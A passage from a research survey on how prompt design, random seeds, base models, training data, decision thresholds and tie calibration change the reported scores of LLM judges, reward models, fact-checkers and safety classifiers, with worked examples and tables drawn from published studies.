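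An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that tuning contributed even less. Qwen2.5-72B with a default prompt agreed with 50% of human votes on a sample of 6,500 LMSys items. That sample differs from the 3,000 test items, so subtracting the figures wouldn't isolate the effect of tuning. But they don't suggest that the search gave the largest judge a big advantage over a sensible default.

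The third test compared each judge's ranking of chatbots with human ratings. The medium-sized tuned judge had a rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for Arena-Hard's original judge, GPT-4. With only 20 chatbots to rank, the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.06, so the difference is weak evidence that the tuned judge is better.

### Rubrics, reasoning and temperature

The amount of information in a judge's prompt can matter more than how the judge answers, which Salinas and colleagues varied. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to rate responses from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with hand-written criteria. They measured the correlation between these ratings and human ones, first with the full prompt and then with parts of it removed.

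| What the prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

With the full prompt, which includes the criteria and the reference answer, Llama and GPT-4o are almost equal. Without either addition, GPT-4o leads by 0.14. A paper that gave both to Llama and neither to GPT-4o would show Llama ahead by 0.15. Much of that lead would come from the extra information rather than from tuning in the usual sense, but the results table would look the same either way.

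The criteria also didn't have to be elaborate. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five.

Yamauchi and colleagues found that the way the final score is produced has a smaller effect. The ratings in the table are means of five sampled answers. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next word, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.666 to 0.635 and Llama's from 0.641 to 0.593. A mean can be an intermediate value such as 4.5, which a single answer or a majority vote can't. This is compatible with the finding that higher temperatures hurt, because Salinas and colleagues weren't averaging repeated answers.

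Step-by-step reasoning barely changed GPT-4o's correlation when the prompt included criteria and a reference answer (0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without). When the prompt included neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Reasoning seems to help most when the judge has to infer what a good response would be.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with newer models. It tested how well six judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell whether an AI agent had called the right software tools in the right order. The judges rated four aspects of each plan as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a program supplied the reference scores. In tests on two judge-agent pairs, changing the temperature moved the average match with the reference scores by at most 0.25 points. Reasoning added at most 0.3 points across 24 comparisons.

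The prompt's structure had the largest effect in these tests. On one judge-agent pairing, a separate rubric for each aspect improved the match by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. On a second pairing the gain was smaller, and on hard queries it turned into a loss. Verma and colleagues also found that showing the judge the correct answer can lower the match, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspect that these judges follow the reference too closely. So a researcher who gives every judge the same rubric and reference may help some judges and hinder others.

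### Running the same judge again

Even with fixed settings, a judge's verdict can change from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a pair's runs disagreed with its majority verdict. A few unstable pairs pulled up this mean, and the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

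These pairs were deliberately close in quality. When rated separately, the two sets of responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of presentation also varied at random between runs, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for the response in a particular position. Judgments on ordinary benchmark items should be more stable.

A shaky verdict on one pair is also a much smaller problem for a benchmark score, since errors in different items partly cancel. Suppose all 350 pairs of a benchmark had an average flip rate of 13.6%. If the flips were independent, the score's standard deviation from run to run would be at most

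$$\sqrt{\frac{0.136 \times 0.864}{350}} = 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. That is still enough to reverse a one-point lead. A majority vote over several runs reduces this noise. Yagubyan estimates that 11 runs are needed, on average, for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

On ten of the questions, Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases. Running the same prompt more times wouldn't remove this effect. The study measures only consistency, so it doesn't show whether either wording made the judge more accurate.

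### The base model under a reward model

The first choice in training a reward model is which language model to build on. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 40 chat models with between 0.5 and 10.3 billion parameters. The comparison was well matched because every model got the same small preference dataset, a search over ten learning rates (how far each training step moves the model's weights), and a checkpoint chosen on a validation set.

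Half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model, so Ahrabian and colleagues treated Llama as the default and looked for better models of similar size. With Bradley-Terry training, the same data and the same tuning budget, Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6 on RewardBench and Gemma 2 2B scored 69.9, a gap of 14.3 points. Among larger models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.7 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.1, a gap of 7.4 points.

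They also trained the same models by regression, using the same responses but with human ratings of qualities such as correctness and coherence as the labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.2, 14.5 points higher than with Bradley-Terry training, and Qwen2.5 7B rose by 10.4 points to 86.5. But the regression models trained for two epochs instead of one and got an extra search for the best way to combine the ratings into one score, so the objective alone may account for only part of these gains.

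The gaps between base models may not carry over to another recipe. Malik and colleagues used two of the same models in their experiments for RewardBench 2, with far more data. When they combined the Tulu preference mix, about 270,000 pairs, with the Skywork mix of about 80,000, Qwen2.5 7B scored 73.3 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.8, a gap of half a point compared with 7.4 points in the earlier study. When they trained on the Tulu data alone, Llama led by 5.7 points. The two studies differ in benchmarks as well as data, but it would be unsafe to conclude from either that one of these models is simply the better base.

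Both teams found that a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions makes a better base for a reward model than the raw pretrained one, by 3 to 11 points for the Llama 3.1 8B family. Their results differ for the later stages of a chat model's training, which use preferences and then checkable answers. Ahrabian and colleagues found that these stages lowered RewardBench scores by about 3 to 4 points. Malik and colleagues saw no loss on RewardBench 2, where the models from the three successive stages scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7.

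### Learning rate, epochs and data

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models in all. In one set of runs, they held the base model (Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning) and the Tulu data fixed, and changed only the learning rate and the number of epochs. Their average scores on RewardBench 2 were:

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
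| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The best and worst runs are 13.7 points apart. A carelessly tuned baseline would lose less than that, since hardly anyone would settle on three epochs at a learning rate where the score falls with every epoch. A more realistic mistake is to follow the usual advice and stop after one epoch, which lowers the score by 3.5 points at the middle learning rate. The size of the drop depends on the rest of the recipe. A second epoch added 1.1 points with the Skywork data and 0.3 with Qwen2.5 7B as the base.

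Changing the data made a larger difference. The table shows Malik and colleagues' best score for each combination of base model and data.

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Combining the datasets raised every model's score by 1.5 to 8.8 points over the better single dataset. Each figure is the best of several runs, so it includes some luck. The number of runs also varied, and most of the early tuning went into the Tulu model. It still came last, so uneven tuning can't explain why the other two models beat it on the combined data.

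Better tuning can raise a reward model's benchmark score without making it more useful for every purpose. Malik and colleagues used several of these reward models to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning and averaged the chatbot's scores on nine tasks. The reward model that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 produced a chatbot that averaged 60.2, while one that scored 60.0 produced a chatbot that averaged 59.5. In best-of-N sampling with 16 responses, the reward model with the higher benchmark score did better than the other by 5.6 points.

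### Five training objectives on one backbone

Many reward model papers propose a new loss function, which is fairly easy to test in a matched comparison. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 reward models from the same small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on the same 99,926 preference pairs. They trained one for each combination of five objectives, four ways of labelling the pairs and three random seeds. A seed fixes random choices in training, such as the starting weights of the new scoring layer.

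One objective was the standard Bradley-Terry loss, and the other four were recent modifications. NormBT adjusts each pair's weight according to how differently the model represents the two responses. BSR discourages the average reward in a batch from drifting away from zero. APLOT adapts the required gap between the scores to each pair, and DARM adds a task in which the model has to match responses to their prompts. With ordinary labels, the accuracies on 22,561 held-out pairs were:

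| Objective | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.32% | 74.88% | 74.55% | 74.58% |
| NormBT | 74.53% | 74.90% | 74.49% | 74.64% |
| BSR | 74.56% | 74.72% | 74.51% | 74.60% |
| APLOT | 73.78% | 73.79% | 73.62% | 73.73% |
| DARM | 73.42% | 73.40% | 73.90% | 73.57% |

None of the four modifications beats the standard loss by more than 0.06 points on average. Changing only the seed moves an objective's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. With one training run per model, a paper could have reported NormBT ahead of Bradley-Terry by 0.6 points or behind it by 0.4, depending on the seeds. APLOT and DARM trail the standard loss by about one point, which is more than the seed variation.

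For another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a second set of Bradley-Terry models with the same three seeds and matching settings. One of these scored 74.90%, while its counterpart in the table scored 74.55%, so fixing the seed evidently didn't make the runs identical.

For this setup, the experiment rules out a general accuracy gain of several points from changing the loss, but it doesn't show that the newer objectives are useless. Their designers also wanted other improvements, such as rewards that respond less to superficial features, and Lin and colleagues do find differences of that kind. All five objectives shared one learning rate and one epoch, which may suit some better than others, and the backbone is tiny by current standards.

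A sixth method, DIR, shows a risk of reimplementing other people's work. Lin and colleagues' adaptation gave almost the same reward to both responses in a pair at all three seeds, and they left it out of the main comparison. If they had included it, DIR would have looked like a very weak baseline, regardless of how well the original method performs.

There is less evidence about how seeds affect larger reward models. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of runs with identical settings, probably trained with different seeds. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9. Two pairs are too few for a good estimate, but a one-point difference between reruns does not seem unusual.

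### Next to the leads of new judges

Leaderboard gaps give a rough idea of how large leads between models tend to be. In Malik and colleagues' list of the top 21 models on RewardBench 2, the median gap between adjacent models is about half a point and the largest is 2 points. Skill-RM's lead over the best scalar reward model, described in the first section, was 0.6 points. The table compares the measured effects with a lead of one to two points. The benchmarks and scales differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

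| What changed | Difference in points | Source | As large as a lead of 1 to 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or reasoning, tool-calling judges | Up to 0.3 | Verma and colleagues | No |
| Random seed, small reward model | 0.2 to 0.6 | Lin and colleagues | No, but as large as the median gap |
| Rerun with the same settings, 8-billion-parameter reward model | About 1 | Malik and colleagues | Yes, at the lower end |
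| Training objective, small reward model | Up to 1.1 | Lin and colleagues | Yes, at the lower end |
| A second epoch, at the two lower learning rates | 0.3 to 3.5 | Malik and colleagues | Often |
| Rubric in place of a free-form prompt, one judge-agent pairing | 4.8 to 6.5 | Verma and colleagues | Yes |
| Combined data in place of the better single dataset | 1.5 to 8.8 | Malik and colleagues | Yes |
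| Best base model of similar size in place of Llama, Bradley-Terry training | 7.4 to 14.3 | Ahrabian and colleagues | Yes |

A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a new loss function is better if the baseline had a different base model, different data or a less carefully chosen number of epochs, since any of these could produce the whole lead. For a prompted judge, differences in the rubric and output format are more likely to explain a lead than differences in temperature.

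Larger leads are harder to attribute to small differences in training. The top model on the RewardBench 2 list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1, which is 11.3 points above the best reward model that Malik and colleagues built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One epoch too few or an unlucky seed wouldn't explain that gap, but different training data might, in which case the lead should be credited to the data.

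## Studies of decision thresholds and ties

Changing the decision threshold can change a results table even when a judge's outputs stay the same. A judge that outputs a score such as 0.37, rather than a label such as "unsafe", needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision. Researchers who propose a new judge usually choose the threshold for both their judge and the baselines.

Much of reward model evaluation avoids this problem because picking the better of two responses requires no threshold. Thresholds matter when the judge must give a verdict on a single item, as safety classifiers, fact-checkers and process reward models do. Pairwise tests need a similar cut-off if human raters can call two responses equally good.

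### Two judges with the same ranking

Suppose two judges score 100 responses, 20 of which are unsafe, and rank them in the same order. The first judge uses a threshold its developers chose carefully, while the second uses a default of 0.5.

| | Chosen threshold | Default of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False alarms | 4 | 0 |
| Precision (share of flagged responses that are unsafe) | 82% | 100% |
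| Recall (share of unsafe responses caught) | 90% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 75% |
| Plain accuracy | 94% | 90% |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With $TP$ unsafe responses caught, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ unsafe responses missed, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

which gives 36/42 for the first judge and 20/30 for the second. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on unsafe and on safe responses. The judges are equally good at telling safe from unsafe, yet the gap is 19 points in F1, 17.5 in balanced accuracy and 4 in plain accuracy.

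The default threshold of 0.5 is a poor choice for F1 even if the scores are well calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the responses with a score of 0.3 are unsafe. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged responses, divided by the number of flagged responses plus the number of unsafe ones. Flagging one more response with score $p$ therefore adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $p$ is above $F_1/2$, so the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. That threshold is 0.43 for a judge that can reach an F1 of 0.86, and it can never exceed 0.5.

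By the same reasoning, the best threshold for balanced accuracy is the share of unsafe responses, which is 0.2 in the example. Only plain accuracy has its best threshold at 0.5. A calibrated judge therefore needs a new threshold when the measure changes and, for balanced accuracy, when the share of unsafe responses changes. Many real judges aren't calibrated, which shifts the best threshold further.

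### Process reward models

Zheng and colleagues chose a threshold for two process reward models, both from Skywork, using the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, which has grade-school problems. The other models already label each step right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues also report results using the best threshold for each of the four parts, chosen with that part's labels. These results show the most that threshold tuning could add. ProcessBench defines its own F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions.

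| Part of ProcessBench | Skywork 1.5B, GSM8K threshold | Skywork 1.5B, best threshold | Skywork 7B, GSM8K threshold | Skywork 7B, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.0 | 59.0 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| MATH | 48.0 | 49.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.3 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.2 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 23.1 |
| Mean | 36.4 | 38.6 | 42.1 | 43.9 |

The means rise by only about two points. Zheng and colleagues also trained a process reward model on human labels for each step, and it averages 56.5. It beats Skywork 7B by 14 points and would still win by more than 12 if Skywork 7B had its best threshold on every part. The baselines got the extra tuning, so it can't explain why they lost. On GSM8K, though, Skywork 7B leads by 2.6 points with a threshold chosen on the same 400 solutions, and that lead may well come from choosing the threshold this way.

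A threshold transfers badly to harder problems partly because their solutions are longer. A solution passes only if every step clears the threshold, and flawless solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. Skywork 7B passes 82.9% of the flawless GSM8K solutions. With the same rate of false alarms per step, it would pass about 73% on OlympiadBench. It passes 31.9%, so length explains only a small part of the drop. With the best threshold for OlympiadBench, it passes 48.1%.

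In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned the decision threshold for their proposed judge, a process reward model trained without labels for individual steps. They treated every step as right if the solution's final answer was right, and as wrong otherwise. Since many of these labels are false, the model can also assign probability to a third, "buffer" outcome. A step counts as an error if its probability of being right falls below the threshold. Sun and colleagues plotted performance against this threshold on ProcessBench and found the best F1 at 0.9. They name no separate validation data, so they appear to have chosen the threshold on the test set.

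Luck in choosing the threshold probably added little to the score, because the benchmark is large and nearby thresholds classify most solutions the same way. The bigger concern is that Sun and colleagues describe no threshold search for the baselines. Their F1 scores for Skywork 7B and several other outside models are identical to those Zheng and colleagues published.

FreePRM averages 53.0, 10.9 points above Skywork 7B. Even with the best threshold on each part, Skywork 7B would trail by about 9 points, so threshold tuning explains little of that lead.

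The most important comparison for the method is with a model trained on the same dataset using its step labels. That model averages 28.9, which is 24.1 points below FreePRM, and it accepts almost every solution. On Omni-MATH, it accepts 95.0% of the error-free solutions but finds the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7. FreePRM accepts 72.6% of the error-free solutions and finds the first error in 27.7% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 40.1.

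A stricter threshold might have helped the baseline a lot. For example, if the baseline could reach 80% on flawless solutions and 15% on flawed ones, its F1 would be 25. The published figures don't show whether it could. Some of the 24-point lead may therefore come from the threshold, and the paper's claim about training without step labels needs a comparison in which both models get the same threshold search.

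### Fact-checkers with fixed and tuned thresholds

The clearest measurements come from fact-checkers, which score how well a document supports a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced several small models for this task and tested them on ten datasets. For every model that outputs a score, the main results use the midpoint of its range as the threshold, usually 0.5. A second set of results uses thresholds tuned for each dataset on validation data. The table shows average balanced accuracy on the test sets, first for two of the new models and then for four baselines.

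| Fact-checker | Fixed midpoint | Tuned on validation data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 0.4 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7 | 73.7 | 1.0 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 | 2.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |

MiniCheck-FT5 scores highest with both midpoint and tuned thresholds, but tuning shrinks its lead over AlignScore, the best older fact-checker, from 4.3 to 2.9 points. Tuning also moves SummaC-CV from last to second among these four baselines. SummaC-CV trails SummaC-ZS by 5.8 points at the midpoint but leads it by 0.9 with tuned thresholds, even though each comparison set both baselines' thresholds in the same way.

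The threshold also changes how much the new training data appears to help. MiniCheck-RBTA is AlignScore's model trained further on synthetic examples, which appear to add 2.3 points at the midpoint threshold of 0.5 and 1.5 with tuned thresholds. The difference is much larger for MiniCheck-FT5. Without the synthetic data, that model scores 59.9 at the midpoint and 69.1 with tuning. Adding the data seems to raise these scores by 14.8 and 6 points, respectively. More than half of the apparent benefit at the midpoint came from making 0.5 a suitable threshold.

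Some users do get that benefit. *MiniCheck* justifies the fixed threshold by the aim of building fact-checkers that people can use on new tasks without further tuning. Publishing both columns lets readers choose the one that fits their situation. The first is more relevant to someone with no labelled data. The second is more relevant to someone who can label a few hundred examples, for whom SummaC-CV is a much better option than the main results suggest.

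An older benchmark, AggreFact, shows how easily an effect with another cause can be blamed on the threshold. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, built it from nine datasets of machine-written news summaries. They first tested fact-checkers with a separate threshold for each dataset. Then, on summaries from the newest group of models, they gave each fact-checker one threshold for each of the two news sources, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. They took the thresholds from validation data. The table shows balanced accuracy on those newer summaries for each source.

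| Fact-checker | CNN/DailyMail, separate | CNN/DailyMail, single | XSum, separate | XSum, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 59.4 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 59.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| SummaC-CV | 70.3 | 61.0 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 63.9 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 66.2 | 56.3 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no after reasoning | 49.7 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

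On CNN/DailyMail, SummaC-CV falls from first place to fifth, and QuestEval ranks first. Something besides the thresholds must have changed, because ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 9.9 points even though its yes-or-no answers need no threshold. The separate-threshold scores are weighted averages over datasets, while the single-threshold scores probably pool all the summaries. The single-threshold results on CNN/DailyMail also have 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±3 to 4 points.

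The XSum results are easier to interpret because both yes-or-no judges' scores change by at most 0.1 points. The five trained fact-checkers' scores change by at most 2.9 points, and the order of all the fact-checkers stays the same. A single threshold slightly lowers accuracy on these summaries without changing the conclusion.

Fact-checkers would probably be less accurate with a single threshold for both news sources than with a separate one for each. Tang and colleagues found that every fact-checker that needs a threshold had a higher average threshold on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. XSum summaries reword their articles more heavily, so even accurate ones tend to get low scores.

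Some judges have no threshold to tune, so it is unclear how to compare them fairly with judges that do. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) proposed *FIZZ*, a fact-checker that splits a summary into small factual claims and checks each against the article. They chose its threshold on validation data. With a single threshold for each news source, FIZZ averages 71.0 on AggreFact's newer summaries, compared with 59.5 for ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers. They remark that ChatGPT-based judges are at a disadvantage because the other methods can adjust their thresholds.

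That is fair for the yes-or-no judges, but two other ChatGPT judges in the same comparison give ratings, one from 0 to 100 and the other from 1 to 5, so they do need thresholds. These two judges average only 54.3 and 57.1. In the MiniCheck results, tuning usually added less than 3 points, so the missing threshold probably accounts for only part of FIZZ's 11.5-point lead.

A judge that answers in words also has a prompt that can be tuned. Tang and colleagues noticed that different prompts could change ChatGPT's results substantially, but they kept the prompts from the original papers. If one method has a threshold to tune and the other has a prompt, leaving both at their defaults isn't obviously fairer than tuning both.

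### Safety classifiers

Some judges that answer in words also provide a usable number. A safety classifier may print "safe" or "unsafe", but anyone with access to the model can read the probability it assigns to each word. If only these two words are possible, choosing the more likely one is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested this default in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. Their benchmark has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven languages used in Southeast Asia, with human-verified labels. They varied the threshold for three models. Two dedicated safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 at a threshold of around 0.1, and their F1 fell as the threshold rose. The threshold made little difference for Gemma-3 27B, a general language model prompted for the task.

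If the scores were calibrated, a best threshold of 0.1 would imply a maximum F1 of only 0.2. Both classifiers separate safe from unsafe content far better than that, so the probabilities they assign to "unsafe" are evidently too low. Their printed verdicts are therefore a poor measure of how well their scores can separate the two.

Suppose a paper proposes a new safety classifier and reports its F1 at the best threshold, but runs ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard at a threshold of 0.5. The new classifier gets an advantage unrelated to how well it recognises harmful content. The same unequal treatment would matter much less if the baseline were Gemma-3 27B. Because the value of tuning depends on the judge, subtracting a fixed number of points from every lead would not correct for it.

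The evidence covers three models, and Tasawong and colleagues found the peak using the benchmark's own labels. A developer who adopted a threshold of 0.1 for different traffic might see more false alarms than expected. The default remains the right setting for a product comparison if users will read only the word the model prints.

### Ties and tie calibration

Pairwise tests have a similar problem when they allow ties. A judge that grades from 1 to 5 will often give two responses the same grade. A scalar reward model almost never gives two responses identical scores, so it can't match a human's tie label unless someone decides how small a difference counts as a tie.

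Researchers who evaluate machine translation have studied this in most detail. Their judges, called metrics, score different systems' translations of the same sentence. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) analysed data from the 2022 metrics competition at the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT). Human experts gave the same score to both translations in 53% of the English-German pairs, usually because neither had any errors. Metric-X, which outputs decimal scores, gave tied scores in 0.7% of pairs, while a metric that prompts GPT-4 did so in 69.6%.

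Earlier competitions used versions of Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, that handled ties differently. The GPT-4 metric ranked first of 18 under one version and fifteenth under another, which counts a tie by the metric as a mistake whenever the humans had a preference. MaTESe, which also produces many ties, scored −0.459 under the second version. Breaking its ties at random would have raised its score to about 0.15 without adding any information about the translations.

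The first version had a different flaw. It is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and the competition left such sentences out of the average, so a metric could improve its score by doing this on difficult sentences. MaTESe scored 0.281 on 773 sentences, and Metric-X scored 0.270 on 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

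Deutsch and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the share of pairs on which the metric and the humans agree, with ties included:

$$acc_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the humans and the metric rank in the same order, $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders, and $T_{hm}$ is the number they both rate as ties. $T_h$ is the number that only the humans rate as ties, and $T_m$ is the number that only the metric rates as ties.

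By itself, this measure would be hopeless for metrics with decimal scores. If humans tie on 53% of pairs, a metric that never ties can't score above 47%, even if it ranks every other pair perfectly. A useless metric that always answers "tie" scores 53%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added a step called tie calibration:

1. Compute the difference between the metric's two scores for every pair of translations.
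2. Take each of these differences in turn as a possible cut-off, $\varepsilon$.
3. Count every pair whose difference falls within $\varepsilon$ as a tie, and keep the metric's ranking for the rest.
4. Compare the results with the human scores and calculate $acc_{eq}$.
5. Keep the $\varepsilon$ that gives the highest value.

In a made-up example, four translations have human scores of 0, 0, −1 and −5, where 0 means no errors, and a metric gives them 0.90, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.40. Without a cut-off, the metric agrees with the humans on five of the six pairs, missing only the tie between the first two translations. A cut-off of 0.05 makes that pair a tie and raises the agreement to six. A cut-off of 0.08 also ties the second and third translations, which lowers the agreement to five.

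A second metric that gives whole-number grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 gets four pairs right. Calibration can't improve this result, because a cut-off can create ties but not break them. In the WMT data, the best cut-off for MaTESe was zero. The best cut-off for the GPT-4 metric was 4, so coarse scores don't always rule out a gain from calibration.

After calibration, Metric-X came first on the English-German data with 60.5%, MaTESe fourth with 58.2%, and the GPT-4 metric sixth with 57.3%. The metric that always ties scored 53.4%. All the metrics scored within about seven points of each other, so small differences in the treatment of ties can matter.

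### Calibrating on the test set

Tie calibration can be criticized for using the test set's human labels to choose the cut-off $\varepsilon$. Deutsch and colleagues tested how well a cut-off carries over from one year's data to another, using the metric BLEURT-20. For English-German, the cut-off changed by 0.03 and accuracy changed by roughly one point, or about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese-English, the cut-offs didn't carry over. They suspect this is because human ratings tied on 23% of the pairs in the 2021 data and 41% in the 2022 data.

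They nevertheless defend calibration on the test set. They argue that one has to estimate the cut-off, a hidden quantity, before comparing metrics, and that every metric gets the same procedure. They also cite earlier work on speech translation that optimised part of the evaluation on the test set.

Both sides were tuned by search, which answers part of the objection. The English-German data also contains about 120,000 pairs, so luck can have little effect on a single number chosen on it.

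But the procedure reveals how often the humans tied in that test set, and metrics with decimal scores can benefit more from this than metrics with a few grades. Somebody who deploys the metric on new translations won't have that information. The calibrated score shows which metric would be best if we already knew how to set its cut-off, which may not be the one that works best in use.

Sentinel metrics are another way to test an evaluation method. Perrella and colleagues designed them in 2024 to lack essential information, so they should rank low. One takes only the translation as input, without the source text or a reference translation, so it can detect clumsy writing but cannot check whether the meaning is right.

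Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested this sentinel with several evaluation methods on the 2024 English-German data. Under $acc_{eq}$ with tie calibration, it came sixth of 26 with 51.7%. The winner had 54.2%, and COMET-22, an established metric that, unlike the sentinel, uses the source text, had 48.2%. The paper proposes a measure that needs no cut-off. It correlates the metric's score differences between translations of the same sentence with the human score differences. Under this measure, the sentinel comes sixteenth.

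Dilanni and Deutsch suggest that the sentinel did well because $acc_{eq}$ treats tiny and huge human preferences as equally important, rather than because of tie calibration. A metric can therefore score well by catching many small errors of style. To test this, they built artificial metrics that each detect one type of error perfectly. Under $acc_{eq}$, the scores of these metrics had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of errors of each type and 0.30 with the severity of those errors. Under the new measure, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.74. The sentinel also came tenth and eleventh under two ordinary correlation measures that involve no tie calibration.

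Another of their results is compatible with the objection. On the 2023 English-German data, they treated two further rounds of human scoring as metrics. The new measure ranked the human rounds first and second, while tie-calibrated $acc_{eq}$ ranked them fifth and eighth. Human scores come in steps of one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so calibration has fewer distinct tie thresholds to choose from. The different weighting of small errors could also produce this result, and nobody has separated the two explanations here. However, a single extreme score can distort the new measure.

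### Measures that need no threshold

For verdicts on single items, the usual way to avoid choosing a threshold is to report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve shows a judge's precision at each level of recall as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and a perfect judge has an area of 1. The two judges in the example above have the same curve because they rank the responses identically, but their thresholds put them at different points on it, one with 90% recall and the other with 50%.

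With AUPRC, neither the proposed judge nor the baseline can gain from a better threshold, and nobody has to decide which threshold is fair. It is therefore a good measure of whether a new training method separates good items from bad ones more reliably. Tasawong and colleagues use it for their main results.

AUPRC is much less informative about how a model performs after deployment. On SEA-SafeguardBench, LlamaGuard-3 8B has the second-highest average AUPRC for classifying responses, at 77.7 out of 100. In the paper's analysis of its verdicts, however, it labelled about 41% of the harmful responses to harmful prompts as safe. A buyer who looked only at the AUPRC would expect a strong filter, but would get one that misses many harmful responses until someone adjusts its decision threshold.

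AUPRC levels are also hard to compare across datasets, because a judge that ranks at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items. The average AUPRC is about 36 points lower on prompts that ask for culturally inappropriate content than on general prompts. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak grasp of local norms. But many of these prompts are labeled "sensitive", which counts as safe in the prompt test, so some of the drop may reflect a smaller share of harmful prompts.

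Some judges don't return enough distinct scores for a full precision-recall curve. Several commercial safety services return only a few levels, such as low, medium and high. Tasawong and colleagues convert these levels to numbers, which gives a curve with only a few points. A judge that returns only yes or no has a single point. Evaluators can compare that point with another judge's curve, but the judge's AUPRC would reflect the missing scores as well as its ability.

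Averaging AUPRC over several datasets can also hide a judge's need for a different threshold on each one. If the judge ranks items well within every dataset, its average will be high even if no single threshold works for all of them. SummaC-CV gained 9.2 points from separate thresholds. This suggests a weakness of this kind, or at least a poor default threshold, which a threshold-free score would have hidden.

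## What published judge papers disclose about their baselines

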